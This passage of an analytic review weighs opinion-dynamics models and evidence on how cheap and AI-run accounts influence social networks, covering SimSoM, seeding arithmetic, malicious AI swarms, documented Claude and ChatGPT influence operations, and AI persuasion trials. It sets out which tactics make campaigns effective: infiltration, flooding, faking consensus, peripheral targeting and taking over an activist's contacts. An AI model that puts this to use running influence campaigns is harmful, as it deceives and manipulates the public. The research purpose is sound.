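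Fernández-Gracia and colleagues set the model's noise to match how widely results varied between counties, and its speed to match how results changed from one election to the next. Without further tuning, the model also reproduced how results become less alike as the distance between counties grows. Starting from the 2000 results, it predicted how far each county's result would be from the national average in 2004. For 80% of counties, the prediction was between 0.6 and 1.5 times the true figure. The researchers stress that the model isn't meant to predict which party wins.

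This is a good fit for such a simple model, but a forecast of no change might have done just as well, because a county that leans Democratic in one election usually does so in the next. The fit also depends heavily on the amount of noise. *Mean Field Voter Model of Election to the House of Representatives* (2017) reports that with the wrong amount, either the geographical pattern disappears or nearby places become too similar.

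Even a perfect fit to vote totals would not show that people copy one another. Suppose there are many tiny districts, each with two ordinary voters and one zealot on each side, and everyone sees everyone. Under the voter rule, both ordinary voters end up on side A in a third of districts, both on side B in another third, and on different sides in the rest. The same split occurs if nobody copies anyone and each voter independently chooses A with a probability that varies by district, with every probability from 0% to 100% equally common.

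The same match holds for districts of any size, so the totals from a single election can't show whether copying or local differences produced them. This weakens the evidence from the Lithuanian parliamentary elections. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* lists them among the noisy voter model's successes because the model explains how their vote shares were distributed.

Changes between elections are more informative. *A voter model on networks and multivariate beta distribution* (2018) reports a correlation of more than 80% between swings in neighbouring US counties, and takes this as evidence for a voter model over a threshold model. But neighbouring counties also share employers and local news, which could make their votes shift together even if voters don't copy each other. Other explanations can also fit election data. *On the Empirical Relevance of the Transient in Opinion Models*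 (2010) reproduced the voting pattern of proportional elections, including Finland's in 2003, with a model in which people vote for the candidate closest to their own views.

Data on individuals allow a harder test. *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations* treats the accounts of political figures and parties as zealots and infers each user's opinion from the network around them. The predictions were accurate, but someone who already supports a party is likely to retweet its accounts, so links would predict opinions even if nobody had influenced anyone. The Honduran trial avoided this problem through random assignment, and found that knowledge and habits passed from counselled households to their friends, and to friends of friends.

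Opinion models have done worst at forecasting. *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models* (2026) fitted several of them to the early years of a real dataset and compared their predictions with later years. The models worked on simulated data but failed on the real data. After fitting, most of them just predicted the previous year's opinions.

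## Does position still matter when accounts are cheap to copy?

Advice on placing seed accounts usually assumes that a campaign has only a few. A campaign that can create thousands has less need for good positions, because in most of the models several accounts in ordinary positions can have as much influence as one in a good position. But an account influences people only if they see its posts, and new accounts start without followers. The campaign is then limited by attention, and position matters mainly because it affects whose attention the campaign can get.

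### Extra seeds instead of better ones

In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) studied how many extra random seeds it takes to do as well as the best possible choice of seeds in a one-way cascade. Each person who hears a piece of news gets one chance to tell each contact, succeeds with probability c, and never forgets the news. They found that either a few extra random seeds are enough, or the news doesn't get far even from the best seeds.

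Their 2018 draft illustrates the result with a large star network in which c, the chance that information passes along a link, is 1/2. A seed at the centre informs half of the outer accounts on average. A single random seed is almost certainly an outer account and informs the centre only half the time, so it reaches about a quarter of the accounts on average. With five random seeds, the chance that at least one informs the centre is 1 − (1/2)⁵, so they reach about 97% as many accounts as the seed at the centre.

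The general argument has three steps:

1. Toss the coin for every link in advance and keep only the links along which the news would pass. The network breaks into separate clusters, and a seed informs everyone in its own cluster and nobody else.
2. Let d be the average number of links per person. If cd is above 1 and the links are random, one giant cluster contains a fixed share of the population, however large the network, and every other cluster is tiny.
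3. The best choice puts one seed in the giant cluster, and its other seeds add almost nothing. Random seeds do nearly as well if just one of them lands there.

If cd is 1.5, the giant cluster contains about 58% of people, so five random seeds all miss it about 1% of the time. In a simulation with 1,000 people, Akbarpour and colleagues found that seven random seeds did at least 95% as well as five chosen by a planner who knew in advance which conversations would succeed. If cd is 1 or less, there is no giant cluster, so even that planner can reach only a tiny share of a large population.

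Hubs don't make careful targeting worthwhile in this model, because random seeds are likely to include one of a hub's many contacts. On a Facebook network of nearly 4,000 users, with c at 5%, ten random seeds informed more people than eleven seeds chosen for their central positions. Central seeds tend to be close together and reach the same people.

Random seeding works less well when time is short, because the news may not get from a random seed to a hub before the deadline. In simulations on Indian village networks, random seeding needed between 3 and 13 extra seeds when the news had only one or two rounds to spread. It also does badly if people need to hear the news from several contacts, since a few scattered seeds rarely have a contact in common.

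Position also matters far more for stopping a cascade than for starting one. On the star, immunising the centre prevents any spread between outer accounts, while immunising a handful of random outer accounts has almost no effect. A platform may therefore need to know the network's structure even if the campaign's operators don't.

### How many ordinary accounts replace a good one?

The cascade model has no rivals and no forgetting. The same comparison in the voter and SIS models gives very different numbers:

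| Model | Well-placed seed | Ordinary seeds needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Voter model, large star, rival zealot linked to an outer account | Zealot linked to the centre | 2 |
| One-way cascade, large star, c = 1/2 | Centre | 5, for 97% of the effect |
| SIS at twice the threshold, the earlier network with 100 hubs | Hub with 200 links | About 20 |
| Voter model, star with 100 outer accounts, no zealots | Centre | 100, which is all of them |

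In the bottom row, the centre has as many link-ends as all the outer accounts together. In the SIS row, each ordinary account has an 11% chance of starting a lasting spread. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty such accounts succeeds is 1 − 0.89²⁰, or 90%, the same as for the hub.

The top row describes a campaign best, since campaign accounts are normally zealots. A random walker on the star is equally likely to end at any zealot linked to an outer account. If the campaign has m such zealots and the rival has one, the campaign wins m/(m + 1) of the users. With two it wins two thirds, the same as with a single zealot linked to the centre. Linking to the centre is therefore worth one extra account here, provided the extra account also gets a follower.

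Broad outreach can also replace good placement. Rossman and Fisher (2021), in *Network hubs cease to be influential in the presence of low levels of advertising*, simulated users who adopt an idea with probability α + βs at each step, where α is the strength of advertising, β is the strength of social influence and s is the share of a user's contacts who have adopted the idea. Without advertising, an idea reached half the network more than twice as fast when it started with the most central of 1,000 users as when it started with a random user.

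Rossman and Fisher measured advertising against the strength at which it saturates the network within 100 steps in half of the runs. At 0.26% of that strength, the advantage of targeting a single seed shrank sharply, and above 3% it almost vanished. Even weak advertising keeps creating new starting points all over the network, so the first one soon stops mattering. Many campaign accounts with scattered followers would have a similar effect. The advantage shrank less with several seeds, but it was much smaller to begin with. Users in this model never drop the idea once they adopt it.

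When people need to hear from several sources, adding random seeds is a poor substitute for planning, but hubs are not necessarily the right seeds. *The Influence "Paradox"* (Hsiao and Christakis, 2026) reports that targeting hubs becomes less effective as links concentrate on them, especially for behaviour that needs a lot of reinforcement. If most links run to one or two hubs, the hubs' followers have few links to one another and can't reinforce the behaviour among themselves. The paper draws on theory, simulations and a trial with 5,773 people in 32 Honduran villages.

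### Attention is the scarce resource

Under the voter rule, campaign accounts that nobody follows have no effect, even if there are ten thousand of them. If a user follows 100 ordinary accounts and m campaign accounts, the user copies a campaign account on m/(100 + m) of turns. That share is about 1% with one campaign account, 9% with ten, and 50% with 100.

A campaign's influence depends on how many of its accounts the average user follows, which is the number of accounts multiplied by the average share of users who follow each one. The average user follows one campaign account whether the campaign has a thousand accounts that each attract 0.1% of users or ten that each attract 10%. Copying accounts therefore helps only if the copies attract followers of their own, and the same is true of replacing deleted accounts.

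The effect of a given share of attention depends on the opposition. Suppose everyone in a large mixed population follows 100 other users and m campaign accounts, and there are no other zealots. The campaign eventually wins everyone, and m affects only the speed. Half of the users have converted after about 70 rounds if m is 1, and after fewer than eight if m is 10. If each user also follows one rival zealot, the campaign's long-run share of users is m/(m + 1), which rises from 50% with one account to 91% with ten.

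Position still matters because some users are easier to influence. A user who follows one campaign account and three others will copy the campaign account a quarter of the time. The campaign would need 33 accounts to have the same influence on someone who follows 100 others. Optimised targeting probably beat targeting hubs in Masuda's one-way network because some users follow few accounts but have large audiences.

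Copies gain a further advantage when people want confirmation. Suppose the user consults two different contacts at random each turn and changes sides only if both support the campaign, while all 100 ordinary contacts oppose it. One campaign account can never succeed because the user needs two supporters. Ten accounts succeed on about 0.8% of turns, and 100 on about 25%. The first few copies add little, but together many copies can imitate the independent sources the user wants.

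This arithmetic assumes that people see only posts from accounts they follow. On many platforms, a recommender system also shows them posts from strangers. In *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction*, Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian use an agent-based model to argue that bots can affect opinion through such a system without any contact with people. If the system learns from everyone's activity, it can learn from the bots' too, so even an account without followers can have influence unless the recommender ignores it.

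### SimSoM: competing for a place in the feed

Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, built a model in which messages compete for limited attention. The model, called SimSoM, uses a real follower network of 10,006 Twitter accounts from 2017, each following about 180 others. They added campaign accounts equal to 5% of that number, or about 500. The simulation then repeats these steps:

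1. An account becomes active. Half of the time it posts a new message, and otherwise it reshares one from its feed.
2. The feed contains the 15 most recent messages from the accounts it follows. The chance of resharing a message is proportional to its appeal, multiplied by the number of times those accounts have shared it and by a factor that falls with its age.
3. The message appears in the feeds of all the account's followers, where it pushes out older messages.

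Each message also has a quality between 0 and 1. Ordinary users mostly post high-quality messages, while campaign accounts post only messages of quality 0. The outcome is the average quality of messages in ordinary users' feeds, relative to a run without a campaign.

A campaign has four tactics:

- Infiltration is the probability that a given user follows a given campaign account.
- Deception is the probability that a campaign message has the highest possible appeal.
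- Flooding means sharing each message many times, so that it looks popular.
- Targeting changes which users follow the campaign accounts, but not how many do.

Truong and colleagues report these results for the first three:

| Infiltration | Flooding | Deception | Relative quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | Maximum | About 70% |
| 1% | 64 times | None | Below 70% |
| 1% | 64 times | Maximum | Below 70% |
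| 10% | None | None | Below 50% |
| 10% | None | Maximum | 40% |
| 10% | 64 times | None | 40% |
| 10% | 64 times | Maximum | 30% |

They conclude that infiltration is the most harmful tactic. But 10% infiltration is a lot. With 500 campaign accounts, the average user follows 50 of them, or 22% of all the accounts they follow. At 1% infiltration, the user follows five, or less than 3%, yet flooding or deception cuts quality by about 30%. Infiltration does the most damage over the ranges tested, but a campaign with few followers can also do a lot of damage through flooding or deception.

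Resharing also makes the damage larger than the campaign's share of follows. Let f be that share and b the share of the feed filled by campaign messages. If all accounts are equally active and users reshare at random, then b = f + (1 − f)b/2, because ordinary accounts reshare half the time. This gives b = 2f/(1 + f), or 36% when f is 22%. The simulated loss is more than 50%. The difference presumably comes from engagement, since campaign accounts make one another's messages look popular by resharing them.

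### Does SimSoM still show a tipping point?

In 2024, Truong and colleagues tested infiltration from 0.01% to 10% and described a large loss of quality, but not the sudden collapse near 1% that was the best-known finding from the model's earlier versions. The model first appeared in *Information Pollution by Social Bots* (2019), whose abstract stressed reaching a "critical fraction" of the network. A revised version, *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019), reported that quality fell abruptly once people followed 1% or more of the bots.

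The two versions differ in too many ways to tell what removed the jump. The earlier one used artificial networks, and users chose messages by perceived quality alone. The later one uses a real network, separates appeal from quality, and adds engagement and recency.

An infiltration rate of 1% cannot be a universal danger level, because its effect depends on the size of the campaign. Infiltration is the share of campaign accounts that each user follows, not the share of users who follow the campaign. At 1%, a user would follow one account from a campaign of 100 and 100 accounts from a campaign of 10,000. Truong and colleagues note that adding campaign accounts has the same effect on quality as raising infiltration. A fixed percentage therefore becomes less informative as accounts get cheaper.

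The finding about hubs has held up better. Lou and colleagues found that targeting hubs did slightly more harm than random targeting when infiltration was low, particularly if users posted few new messages, but less harm when infiltration exceeded 1%. In the 2024 version, targeting hubs at 10% infiltration also left average quality significantly higher than random targeting. Truong and colleagues saw significant effects of targeting only when infiltration was high enough, so the small advantage of hubs at low infiltration remains unconfirmed on the real network.

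Targeting hubs backfires because a feed holds only 15 messages. Once campaign messages fill a hub's feed, adding more can't make the feed worse, and the messages crowd one another out before the hub can reshare them. Meanwhile, users with smaller audiences see fewer campaign messages. Targeting liberals, conservatives or people who already shared a lot of misinformation also reduced the average harm, for similar reasons.

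Random infiltration did less damage when Truong and colleagues rewired the links to remove the hubs, so the hubs had not been protecting the network. In the original network, good messages are concentrated around hubs and compete with one another, while the campaign's messages are spread evenly.

The simulated network limits how far these results apply. To speed up the simulations, Truong and colleagues kept only a densely connected core of the Twitter data and then thinned out its links. The test therefore compares targets within that core and leaves out truly peripheral users. The simulated users also never unfollow anyone and are never recommended posts from strangers.

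The agents in SimSoM have no opinions, so the model can't show whether a lower-quality feed would change what people believe or whether they might just scroll past it. Truong and colleagues say they studied the suppression of good information, not whether a campaign can persuade people of a particular view. They also leave open how targeting works for an attacker with limited resources, where position should matter most.

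### Can a campaign account have too many connections?

In some models, a well-connected account spreads its opinion less far than a poorly connected one. In *The strength of weak bots*, Keijzer and Mäs (2021) added a bot to Robert Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. People in that model are more likely to copy those who resemble them.

In the version that Keijzer and Mäs published as code, users are arranged in a ring and linked to their nearest neighbours. Each user has a list of features, such as musical taste or political party, with one of several traits for each feature. When one user sends a trait to another, the receiver adopts it with a probability equal to the similarity between the two users. The bot sends traits but never changes its own.

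Suppose two neighbours share all five of their traits, and one then copies a single trait from the bot. They still agree on four out of five, so the other has an 80% chance of adopting the new trait when the first user sends it. If the first user has copied four traits from the bot, that chance falls to 20%. Once the first user has copied all five, the two have nothing in common and stop influencing each other.

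In Keijzer and Mäs's model, highly active, well-connected bots could strongly influence their direct contacts, but those contacts then differed too much from their own neighbours to pass the content on. Weaker bots changed people less, so their content spread further. The result held under several changes to the model, including some that made it more like an online network. It depends on people discounting those who differ from them, which neither the voter rule nor the SIS rule includes. It also suggests that ten copies in one person's feed could be worse for a campaign than one copy in each of ten feeds.

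Both the number of bots and their position in the network matter in the model from *Are social bots a real threat?* (Ross, Pilz and colleagues, 2019). The model builds on the "spiral of silence", the theory that people keep quiet when they think most others disagree with them. Their silence makes the other side look larger, so more people fall silent. Bots can start this process without persuading anyone, because they only have to change which side seems to be winning.

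In a highly polarised network, bots making up 2% to 4% of the participants could be enough to tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases, depending on their position and the network's density. This is far below the roughly 25% that Centola and colleagues needed to overturn a convention among real people. But the two figures measure different things, since someone who stops speaking up has not changed their mind and may still vote the same way in private.

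Ross and colleagues also report that the most central user determined the final consensus 60% to 70% of the time. With two equally popular opinions, a randomly chosen user would end up on the winning side about half the time. If the 60% to 70% figure just counts how often the central user's side won, being the most central raised a user's chance of winning by only 10 to 20 percentage points.

### What do researchers expect from AI swarms?

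The most prominent warning about cheap AI accounts is a policy article in *Science*, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026). Its 22 authors include Filippo Menczer, who helped create SimSoM, and Nicholas Christakis, who worked on several of the experiments with bots and villages.

A malicious AI swarm is a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. The agents need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older botnets are easier to detect because they repeat similar messages on a schedule, whereas a swarm could look like many unrelated people who happen to agree.

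The main danger they describe is "synthetic consensus", in which agents plant the same idea in many different communities so that people in each one believe it has broad support. This fits both the case in which users want several sources and the spiral of silence, because both depend on how many independent people seem to agree. Accounts that are easy to copy are well suited to faking that agreement.

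Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that agents could work at the periphery of a network instead of at its centre. They cite a 2015 study by Barberá and colleagues as evidence that mobilisation often begins there. The article calls its pathways to harm conditional claims, but its references support some more than others.

| Claim | Support cited in the article |
|---|---|
| Language models can change people's beliefs | Laboratory experiments |
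| Political campaigns already use AI-made material | Deepfakes during 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States |
| Operators flood the web to influence future AI models | Patterns in the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which suggest this aim |
| Agents can infiltrate communities and win followers | SimSoM |
| Decentralised agents can affect a whole network | Shirado and Christakis's colouring game |
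| Swarms may tip social norms | Centola and colleagues' naming experiment |
| Swarms could run millions of small tests to improve their messages | None; a projection |

The fourth row is the weak point. Followers are the scarce resource, and SimSoM can't show that AI agents can win them, because the modellers set the level of infiltration before the simulation starts. The colouring game is also weak evidence about persuasion, because its players succeeded by differing from their neighbours rather than copying them.

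The warning is still reasonable. Language-model agents can already work together in large numbers, so the technical side of the forecast is less speculative than the social side. We don't yet know whether people will follow such accounts, keep following them and believe them. Schroeder and colleagues themselves point out that Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, though they attribute this partly to the limits of human operators.

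The models only partly support targeting the periphery. Users with few links are better targets when time is short, when a campaign has far fewer resources than its rival, or when messages get garbled on the way. In SimSoM, covering the whole network works better than concentrating on hubs, but covering the whole network isn't the same as concentrating on the periphery. Every form of targeting that significantly changed the result in SimSoM did less harm on average than random coverage. A campaign with almost unlimited accounts seems to have little reason to choose between the core and the periphery, unless peripheral users are easier to befriend or platforms watch them less closely.

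### Why simulated users are weak evidence

Language models can also act as the users in a simulation, which Truong and colleagues mention as a possible way to make simulated behaviour more realistic. Schroeder and colleagues recommend placing AI agents in synthetic networks to test detection systems, and suggest that this may be the only reliable way to learn how swarms behave.

Using language models to simulate campaign accounts makes good sense for testing detectors. The simulation is realistic because language models would also run the real accounts. A language model is a much less convincing stand-in for a person reading the posts.

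The first problem is that a simulated user normally processes every message in its prompt, while a real user may scroll past nearly all of them. A simulation that places campaign posts directly in front of its users therefore skips the campaign's hardest problem, which is getting attention. It can show which messages persuade a language model, but not how many people would read them.

A large number of simulated users can also be misleading. Ten thousand agents built on one language model share its training and quirks, even if each has a different name, age and political history. Adding more agents makes the average more precise but no more representative of real users. If the same model also writes the campaign's messages, the agents may be unusually easy to persuade because the arguments are in the model's own style.

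Unlike people, simulated users also lose no friendships by changing sides, and they have no years of experience to weigh against a well-written post. Developers train language models to be helpful and follow instructions, which could make them easier to persuade or make them stick to whatever opinion their instructions assign. Either tendency would distort the result, and it is hard to know in advance which will be stronger.

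There is some direct evidence that AI agents and people are not interchangeable in groups. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, where groups described shapes, replacing people with agents changed how much the group agreed. The size of that effect may not carry over to politics, but it is a reason not to treat agents as simply cheaper human participants.

Groups of language models can have tipping points of their own. Schroeder and colleagues warn that societies of agents could suddenly shift their norms, citing a 2025 study by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli. These tipping points matter for predicting what a swarm might do and for keeping it under its operator's control, but they don't show what share of campaign accounts would tip a human community.

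Simpler simulations, though no more lifelike, make it easier to see why users change their minds. In *Static and Dynamic Strategies for Influencing Opinions in Social Networks* (Tarantino, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), users move towards the average opinion of contacts whose views are already close to their own. The researchers place stubborn agents by number of links, PageRank, core membership and several other measures. Anyone who doubts a result can change the rule and rerun the simulation. With language-model users, the rule is implicit in the model, and an apparent effect of network position could come from the wording of the prompt.

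A fairer test would compare simulated users with people in experiments whose human results are already known. For example, researchers could give simulated users the network and payoffs from Stewart and colleagues' voter game and check whether the links help the favoured party as much as they did among people. The researchers would need to rule out that the paper was in the language model's training data. If simulated users matched the human results in several unpublished experiments, that would be a good reason to take them more seriously.

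## What do real campaigns and AI persuasion trials show?

Real campaigns have far more trouble getting attention than getting accounts. The deceptive networks that reached the most people in 2020 relied on outsiders to reshare their posts, and most known campaigns that use AI have found hardly any audience. In trials, AI changed opinions considerably in an open conversation, but very little when it had to wait for a suitable moment. The trials did not measure whether the people AI persuades go on to persuade others, so they provide only part of the evidence needed for a voter or SIS model.

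### How deceptive networks reached millions

Researchers usually have to guess who saw a campaign's posts based on who followed or mentioned its accounts. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead used Meta's records of what users viewed to study 49 deceptive networks that Meta had identified around the election. Thirteen pursued strategic goals, mostly political, and 36 seemed to use politics to make money, for example by luring people to websites. The 49 networks together ran 4,101 Facebook accounts and 613 Instagram accounts.

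Over eight months, these networks reached at least 37 million American adults on Facebook, about 15% of active users. Three networks accounted for over 70% of the people reached on Facebook and Instagram, but eight of the 49 reached fewer than 1,000 people each on Facebook.

A user could see a post directly from a network's account, or indirectly when someone outside the network reshared it. The table shows the three dominant networks and, for comparison, two others with large direct audiences. FMO is the paper's label for a financially motivated network.

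| Network | Reached directly | Reached through outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rally Forge, a US marketing firm | 1.3 million | 13.0 million | 13.4 million |
| FMO27, a group in Kosovo | 3.6 million | 7.7 million | 10.5 million |
| FMO34 | 0.5 million | 9.4 million | 9.7 million |
| FMO29 | 2.3 million | 0.2 million | 2.4 million |
| Truthmedia, based in a dozen countries | 1.6 million | 0.7 million | 2.0 million |

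The totals are smaller than the sums because some people saw posts both ways. Truthmedia reached more people directly than Rally Forge did, but Rally Forge reached nearly seven times as many overall.

In the SIS model, short chains of sharing can produce such a gap. If each person who sees a network's posts leads, on average, to R more people seeing them, the total audience is the direct audience divided by 1 − R. This gives an R of about 0.9 for Rally Forge and 0.2 for Truthmedia. When R is near 1, a small change in it greatly changes the total audience. With an R of 0.8 instead of 0.9, Rally Forge would have reached about half as many people. These estimates are rough because a few resharers with huge audiences could produce the same totals as many with small ones.

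Only 5.67% of the Facebook users who saw network content reshared any of it, but they numbered about two million, compared with 4,101 campaign accounts.

These figures suggest that a campaign account's audience matters less than whether its posts reach people who will share them. The number of accounts wasn't decisive either, since the Kosovo group used a hijacked comedy page and six fake users, while the average network had 84 Facebook accounts.

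But the data don't show why outsiders reshared some networks' posts so much more than others'. The first people to see Rally Forge's posts may have been unusually well connected, which would be an effect of position. The posts may also have been more appealing. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to send the same posts from accounts in different network positions.

Resharing also differs from conversion in the voter and SIS models, where a user has to adopt an opinion before passing it on. On Facebook, people can reshare a post they already agreed with or want to mock. A campaign can therefore reach millions of people without changing anyone's mind.

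### A large audience but a small share of attention

The average Facebook user who saw anything from these networks saw fewer than five of their posts in eight months. Appel and colleagues also had individual data on consenting research participants. Among those who saw any network content in the 41 days before the election, it made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they viewed, and 3% at the 99th percentile.

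Under the voter rule, the effect of 0.3% depends on how much other content comes from sources that never change their minds. Suppose users copy sources in proportion to what they see, and committed sources such as parties and partisan media supply 20% of political content, half on each side. A campaign that adds 0.3 percentage points to one side then raises that side's long-run share from 50% to 50.7%. If committed sources supplied only 2%, the same campaign would raise it to 56.5%. A US presidential election is presumably much closer to the first case, but a local dispute that few people follow might be closer to the second.

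Exposure is also spread unevenly, which averages don't show. On Facebook, 1% of active users accounted for 55% of all views of network content, and on Instagram 1% accounted for 96%. People who saw the content tended to be older and more conservative than other users, and to spend more time on Facebook. SimSoM, by contrast, exposes users to campaign accounts at random unless the modeller chooses a target group. If a real campaign's posts mostly reach people who already agree with them, the campaign has few users left to win over.

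Exposure to Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016 was also highly concentrated. Eady and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2023) linked Americans' survey answers to their Twitter feeds and found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures. They found no meaningful relationship between seeing the accounts and changes in attitudes or voting.

Appel and colleagues looked for similar relationships among 72,962 survey participants, but only two networks had reached enough of them, and both were financially motivated. People who had seen those networks' posts were worse at telling true from false information. Most of that difference disappeared when the researchers compared these people with others who had been similar to them before they saw the posts.

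Neither result rules out an effect from the campaigns. Users were not randomly assigned to see the posts, and Appel and colleagues warn that unmeasured differences between users could easily distort their estimates. A large effect on the average exposed user seems unlikely given how little they saw, but a shift of a fraction of a point would be very hard to detect this way.

### How central are bots?

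Bots seem to be moderately central in real networks. González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, studied Twitter during the 2017 Catalan referendum and the yellow-vest protests in France. Verified accounts, which then mostly belonged to well-known people and organisations, were much more visible than unverified bots, but the bots attracted more attention than ordinary human accounts.

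The finding is inconsistent with bots acting as hubs or interacting only with each other. It is weak evidence about any particular campaign, because software could only estimate which accounts were automated, and many automated accounts have nothing to do with persuasion.

### What have campaigns that use AI achieved?

A batch of tweets written by ChatGPT comes closer to testing the effect of network position. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network, in which one prompt produced seven tweets. Six appeared on X, each from a different account. The most viewed, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while the least viewed, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57.

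OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. The figures support this, since the larger account had more than 700 times as many followers but only about four times as many views per follower. But the tweets were not identical, and OpenAI gives figures for only these two accounts.

Most other documented campaigns resemble the smaller account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine cases in which people used its model, Claude, for influence operations, and OpenAI has described several involving ChatGPT. The table lists the cases with the clearest figures.

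| Campaign | Size | Known response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts | No evidence of reaching real communities | Anthropic |
| Political content for hire, six continents | 70 fake news sites with matching X accounts, and over 250 commenting accounts | Little engagement with most of at least 8,913 articles | Anthropic |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to UAE officials | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Present on several platforms; wider attention not shown | Anthropic |
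| Defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Six Facebook pages and various commenting accounts | A few hundred followers per page; fewer than ten reactions to a typical post | OpenAI |
| Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister | Platforms removed almost 200 accounts within days, according to the operator | Fewer than ten views per YouTube video; at most 108 for an image on Pixiv | OpenAI |

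So a thousand accounts can have less reach than the Kosovo group's seven. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports a similar failure by two campaigns on X, one of which blamed data centres for higher electricity prices. Most of their posts got little or no visible engagement. Accounts in a connected network had few or no followers.

The campaigns that found an audience usually did so through outlets that already had one. Anthropic reports that the widest genuine reach came through state media, including radio and television. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare material for daily broadcasts on an FM station. A pro-Russian campaign in Africa had little success with its own Facebook pages, one of which had about 3,000 followers, but it placed articles credited to an invented academic on established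 news sites. OpenAI investigated this campaign on a lead from Meta, which banned the pages.

One operation instead used a real Iranian activist's existing contacts. Its operators had Claude study about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, copy his style and hold political conversations with those contacts. Anthropic linked the operation to an exiled Iranian opposition group. In the models, this is equivalent to taking over an existing account's links instead of building new ones. The contacts may also have trusted the activist more than they would trust a stranger. Anthropic doesn't report whether any of them changed their minds.

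In most of these cases AI wrote posts, planned campaigns or built software, while people chose the aims and targets. In some, AI did more. For example, AiNews' *Anthropic Details Misuse of Claude AI in Influence and Fraud Campaigns* describes an earlier operation in which Claude made tactical decisions for over 100 bot accounts. None of the documented campaigns clearly matches the adaptive swarms that Schroeder and colleagues expect, so the campaigns' failures are only limited evidence about what such swarms could do.

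The sample is also biased towards failed campaigns. AI companies find the operations that use their own models and leave traces, and Anthropic says it stopped several before they could build an audience. A campaign that ran on a downloaded model and passed for a group of ordinary people might not appear in any report. Visible engagement is an imperfect measure too, because many people read posts without reacting and campaigns can fake reactions. The Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded millions of views and likes, which Anthropic could not verify.

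### Will people follow an AI account?

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* tested whether people choose to follow an AI account once they have seen it. The study put 1,265 people in groups of 10 to 28. In each of three rounds, participants rated how much they believed a political statement, saw other people's answers and could revise their own. Some saw three human answers, while others saw two human answers and one from a language model, which argued for the truth in a style chosen to suit each participant.

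Participants then had to follow three of six accounts. Of those who had the AI among their options, 70.2% followed it at least once, and 54.4% of these followed it in all three rounds.

The first figure is less notable than it sounds, because someone who picks three of six accounts at random has a 50% chance of following the AI in any one round. Together, the two percentages imply that between 49% and 60% of participants followed it in an average round, so people may have liked it slightly more than the other accounts, or no more than them. Opinions of it seem to have been divided, since about 38% followed it every time and 30% never did, whereas independent random choices would put only 12.5% in each group. Part of this split may be inertia, because participants could keep following the accounts they had chosen before.

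The paper also reports that people with an AI in their network followed humans with more accurate beliefs. The humans they followed had an average score of 1.55, compared with 2.02 in the groups without AI, on a scale from 0 (fully accurate) to 4 (least accurate). But the calculation leaves out the most accurate account that each participant followed. This excluded the AI for participants who followed it, so all the humans they followed still counted, while in the groups without AI it excluded the most accurate human each participant followed.

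This difference in method favours the AI groups. If beliefs were spread evenly along the scale and people followed others at random, the difference in method would create a gap of 0.6 in any round where a participant followed the AI. The reported gap is 0.47, so the method might account for much of it.

Participants' beliefs moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale when they saw the AI's answer, and 0.10 points when they saw only human answers. One of the paper's tables swaps the two figures. The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is far weaker than current ones.

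These results don't give an infiltration rate for a real campaign, because the experimenters showed the AI to every participant and required everyone to follow three accounts. On a real platform, people first have to notice a new account, and they can ignore it. The AI also told the truth, which may have made it more attractive than a deceptive account would be. The experiment does suggest that artificial accounts don't necessarily put people off, since 51% of those who saw the AI said afterwards that they had interacted with a bot, and many followed it anyway.

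### How persuasive is AI once people are listening?

Current AI systems can be more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again.

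In the first two experiments, AI raised agreement by an average of 13.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an unrelated chat. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. In the third experiment, professional canvassers raised it by 6.9 points. In the fourth, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence and canvassers by 7 pence.

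The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An AI-run account that posts short comments would presumably lose much of this advantage. A campaign might make up for this by using many accounts that each add a short argument, but the experiments didn't test that.

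They also avoided the problem of getting people's attention by paying them to take part in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when AI has to find its own opportunities to persuade. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters used for four weeks before the test began.

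Over the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
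|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
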